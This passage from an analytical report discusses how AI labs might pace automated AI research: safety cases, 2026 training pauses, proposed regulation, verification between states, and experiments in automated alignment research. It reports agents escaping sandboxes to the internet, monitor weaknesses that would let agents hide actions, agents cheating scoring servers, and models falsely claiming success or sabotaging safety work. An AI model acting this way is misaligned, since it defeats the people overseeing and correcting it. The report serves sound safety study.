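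Pachocki wants labs to build up "safety cases" as their models become more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a lab that wants to let an agent edit its training code might argue that the agent can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch a harmful edit, and that staff could reverse it. Each claim would need its own tests, and an independent reviewer would have to be able to reject the argument.

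OpenAI's experience this autumn shows how such claims can fail. The company set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in the monitoring, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. A safety case that relied on those monitors would have been wrong, and OpenAI needed outsiders to find the problem. Pachocki adds that reading a model's written reasoning, OpenAI's main way of monitoring it, is becoming less reliable.

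If a safety case fails while a system is running, someone has to be able to stop the system. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads, such as one training run or one group of agents, while the lab's customers keep using its products. The operator would probably need help from the lab or an embedded evaluator to identify the right workload, because many computing jobs look alike from outside. Chan and colleagues also suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would both contain the agents and protect them from intruders. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a lab's code, data and models, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence its successors.

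### What the labs have done so far

The table compares three of the slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage of training a model.

| Lab and month | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and rapid internal progress | Two weeks |
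| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, then restarted it on 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

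OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had rated "High" for self-improvement.

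Anthropic's record is mixed. Transformer reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. But during the summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it postponed pretraining its next model until January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by then. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

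The November delay is the best evidence that a lab will slow down without an accident to force it, because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. But smaller-scale research is continuing, so Anthropic should start in January with better ideas than it had in November, and the delay will probably set back its next model by less than six weeks.

Anthropic is also testing a rule meant to slow its own research. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. If the new model made research 30% faster, the wait would delay that research by about three days. The trial is a useful way to find out whether the rule works in practice, but the rule hardly slows research yet.

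Neither company has stopped releasing models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, claims that Anthropic has since put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Even if it has, holding back releases is different from slowing the loop. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, when he supported Amodei's first essay, thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

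### What the law covers

Existing law mostly requires labs to disclose information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York make frontier developers publish a safety framework, a summary of their tests and an account of each model's risks. For systems used only inside a company, regulators in those states get the quarterly summaries that Kwon and Casper criticised. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover automated research inside labs or don't specify which measures a lab must report.

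Amodei has moved in stages towards stricter rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his call for outside testing of models, including their ability to automate AI research. He wanted an agency to be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as US regulators can keep an unsafe aircraft from flying. In November, Amodei (2026) extended his demands to the period before release in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and again when they start using it internally. A regulator could stop either if the risks were unacceptable.

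Federal law would set a minimum, and states could be stricter in many areas. A company that obeyed the rules would still be liable if its carelessness caused harm. These are proposals for a Congress that Democrats will control from January 2027. The White House accord that leading labs signed in September also supports embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary.

### Too weak or too strong

People who want a halt think these conditions are far too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar calls for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", which he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed in a bill. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He argues that by trying to lead on safety while building frontier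 AI, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race on safety, and that this is a bad trade if its safety standards are inadequate.

Anthropic's dropped pledge supports the narrower complaint that companies abandon voluntary conditions under competition. The company evidently decided that promising to stop even if others didn't could hurt it too much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation similarly. Amodei accepts that companies can't be left to police themselves, because one that breaks the rules can endanger everyone even if the others follow them. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

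Other critics fear that the rules would protect the companies that asked for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that labs with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and shut out newcomers, as many critics of regulation already suspected. He also said that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Chan and colleagues recognise a version of this danger, in which a government slows every company except a favoured one. The investor David Sacks dismissed Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for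 AI*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

Pacing could entrench the leading labs, depending on the conditions imposed. Audits and safety cases favour incumbents because they cost a small lab a larger share of its budget than a big one. A waiting period favours the followers if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, because the leader has to wait while they catch up. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not a well-funded challenger.

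That help for followers worries people who fear China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead. A law would at least slow all the American labs together, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

### Whether states could check each other

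How long the United States could slow its labs alone depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose American labs obey a 90-day wait and Chinese labs don't, but each new model helps both equally. If a new model makes research 30% faster, the American labs lose about 21 days of their lead per generation, and a six-month lead lasts eight generations. If it makes research ten times faster, they lose 81 days per generation, and the same lead is gone by the third. So a country can limit its labs before its rivals do while progress is gradual. In an intelligence explosion, it would need its rivals to accept the same limit and would need to know that they were keeping to it.

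A 90-day waiting period would restrict labs less than the halt that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose, but it would be harder to verify. The halt would ban any training run above a certain size. Under a waiting period, one training run could be legal and an identical one illegal, because the first used research by a model that had finished its 90 days and the second used research by a model that hadn't. An inspector would need to see which model had done which work inside the lab.

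Embedded evaluators could see this in principle, but neither government is likely to trust evaluators chosen by the other. Each would want its own inspectors, or neutral ones, in the other's labs with something like an employee's access, which would put them in a good position to steal the research. Granting that access is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's policy, which includes tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft.

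Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in pacing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't let either country check what the other is training.

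Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on verification now, along with incident sharing and war games. The employees ask for much the same in their letter. Until verification methods exist, the labs can meet most of their own conditions but can't prove to another country that they have.

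## Whether automated safety research could keep pace

Waiting periods and pauses give a lab time for safety research, but the value of that time depends on who does the work. If AI could do the research ten times faster than humans, a 90-day wait would produce about two and a half years' worth of human research. The case for a careful lab building the loop depends more on whether AI can do this than on anything else.

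### The plan to have AI align AI

OpenAI adopted this idea as policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. AI would help people judge work they couldn't judge alone and would search models for bad behaviour. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

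Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Both men have since left OpenAI, and Leike later co-wrote a report on an Anthropic experiment that tests part of the plan.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the fullest argument for hoping that automated safety research could keep pace. Carlsmith worries most that AI could speed up work on its own capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. He therefore wants labs to aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

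Building an automated safety researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do safety research too. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building the researcher first, and probably faster. Even if they couldn't do it unaided, they might still manage to build the researcher and get its help with the rest. But this argument doesn't show that a lab would have enough time, or that it would notice if its automated researcher did bad work.

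### Work with a score and work without one

Lermen expects automation to help capability research more than safety research because capabilities have clearer scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the best models solved roughly 20% of the problems when it came out in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026. Whether a model is honest or would accept correction is much harder to score. A model can also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, but it can't easily fake a solution to a problem that is beyond it. Some safety questions don't have agreed answers, such as what a model should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. Lermen doesn't measure how much larger the speed-up for capability research would be.

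Capability scores aren't as trustworthy as this suggests, because agents have cheated on those too. Carlsmith points out that such problems would also slow capability research, and companies have good commercial reasons to solve them. But a lab that believes a false safety result may lose control of a system, which is worse than the wasted training run that may follow from a false capability result.

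Carlsmith sorts research by whether people can judge it by a number, by experiments or mathematics, or only by thinking it through. Much alignment research is experimental, like biology, but its experiments run at computer speed and often need less compute than capability experiments. He is fairly optimistic about automating this experimental work. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying new dangers or arguing that a whole system is safe, because people often can't agree on whether such work is right.

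He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, a lab could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reproduce those results. If they can, similar methods might help people judge safety arguments that they can't check directly.

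Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that a lab may count the same evidence several times. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but one time in five if they share a blind spot. Shared blind spots are more likely if copies of one AI designed all the tests.

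AIs doing research may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors reviewers can't see. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder.

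Human researchers make many mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Their error did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a lab that wrongly trusts a very powerful system might not be able to recover from its mistake.

### Learning from a weak teacher

Labs already automate parts of safety research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models that interpret other models' inner workings, monitor their reasoning and look for misuse. All of this belongs to the lowest level of a four-level scale from the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At that level, people write the overall procedure and AI does some of the tasks.

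Anthropic has gone further on problems where results can be clearly scored. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small teacher model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat answers was better.

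The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But they worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week. They could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

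The results carried over only partly to other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where its score was about double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect a better version of the idea might work.

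The agents also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. It calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because the problem has a single objective score.

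### Ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a wider range of problems. The researchers had agents running on Opus 4.8 fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and trying them out. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The rules forbade the agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

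A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public benchmarks that measured its fault, with language models grading some of the answers. If the agents failed to improve the model on any one benchmark, the whole score was zero. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

These results held up better outside the original test than those from April. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. But nobody tested whether the fixes would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model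 would normally go through.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the researchers had only one attempt and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is somewhat inflated.

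Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, exaggerates the difference further because the 20% is the average of the human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which would put that idea at around 65–70%. So at least one researcher came fairly close in a single attempt.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might have missed an agent that hid its intentions.

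Another trial came closer to OpenAI's original plan, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% of the gap after Anthropic's full safety training.

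That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%. The early version had also already received some safety training. Two index points are only about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, so this is weak evidence about aligning a much more capable successor.

The August results weaken Lermen's argument, because they show that agents can make progress on several safety problems once people have built good tests. They don't show that agents could build those tests, or recognise a danger nobody has described yet. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, a lab would need 144 times as many chips to test ideas at the same rate.

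### How much effort safety would need

Neither experiment measured whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capability work. If it speeds up safety work less, a lab could make up the difference by moving researchers and chips to safety.

Suppose automation makes capability work ten times faster but safety work only three times faster, and that progress is proportional to effort. Safety would then need about 3.3 times its former share of the lab's effort to become ten times faster too. That is impossible if its share was already above 30%.

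The lab could still keep the old ratio of safety progress to capability progress, because moving chips to safety research also slows capability research. The table shows what this would take.

| Safety's share of effort before automation | Share needed to make safety work 10 times faster | Share needed to keep the old ratio | Speed-up of both at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 15% | 9.0 times |
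| 10% | 33% | 27% | 8.1 times |
| 20% | 67% | 45% | 6.8 times |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 5.9 times |
| 40% | Impossible | 69% | 5.2 times |

A lab that had put 20% of its effort into safety would have to raise that to 45%, and its capabilities would advance 6.8 times faster instead of ten. A lab without close rivals could accept the slower progress, but in a race, a competitor that kept its safety share at 20% would pull ahead.

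Diminishing returns would make this harder. If λ, the exponent for extra effort in the growth model, were 0.7 for safety work, safety would need 5.6 times its former effort to become ten times faster. A lab whose safety share started above 18% could not provide that much. The old ratio may also be too low, given Pachocki's doubts about scaling at full speed.

The compute promised to safety research also has to grow with the lab's total. OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If a lab made such a promise and then tripled its compute, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

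### If the AI researchers are misaligned

More effort wouldn't help if the AIs doing the research were working against the lab. Carlsmith warns that they could sabotage safety research or hold back their best ideas. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were secretly seeking power, and he found it plausible that the first automated alignment researchers wouldn't be either.

If a lab couldn't rule this out, Carlsmith thinks it might still use such systems for work that people can check, for example by repeating an experiment. He calls this very dangerous and would do it only until the lab had developed AI researchers it could trust. Such systems would be less useful for conceptual work, which people can't check in that way.

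Anthropic is also unsure. In a report quoted by The Decoder, it calls solving alignment under full self-improvement "something we are least certain about". The essay *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that handing research over to AIs might go well at first and make people complacent. The August results could encourage such complacency if a lab took success on ten known faults as evidence that it would also succeed on unknown ones.

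### Results that would support the hope

A lab could start by repeating the August experiment on a full-sized model, then putting that model through its usual further training. Outside evaluators would then run tests on it that neither the lab nor its agents had seen. If the improvements lasted, automated safety research would have passed the test that the April method failed on Sonnet 4.

A trial that randomly assigns teams a newer or older model could also compare how much the newer model speeds up safety and capabilities research, if half the teams in each group worked on safety and half on capabilities. If the newer model helped safety teams at least as much as capabilities teams, the lab could maintain its old ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress without shifting effort from one to the other. The lab would need to include some open-ended safety problems, or the comparison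 would cover only the work that is easiest to automate.

Research that can't be scored needs a different kind of test. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle errors into philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI helps people find errors they had missed. A lab could do the same with safety assessments. If reviewers found nearly all the planted errors, including kinds that people don't usually make, this would partly answer the objection from Bowkis and colleagues.

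The lab could also test whether its researchers can anticipate new dangers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from what researchers know about earlier generations. Correct predictions would show that safety research could prepare for at least some faults before they appeared. So far, labs have often learned about faults after they appeared, as OpenAI did with its long-running internal model.
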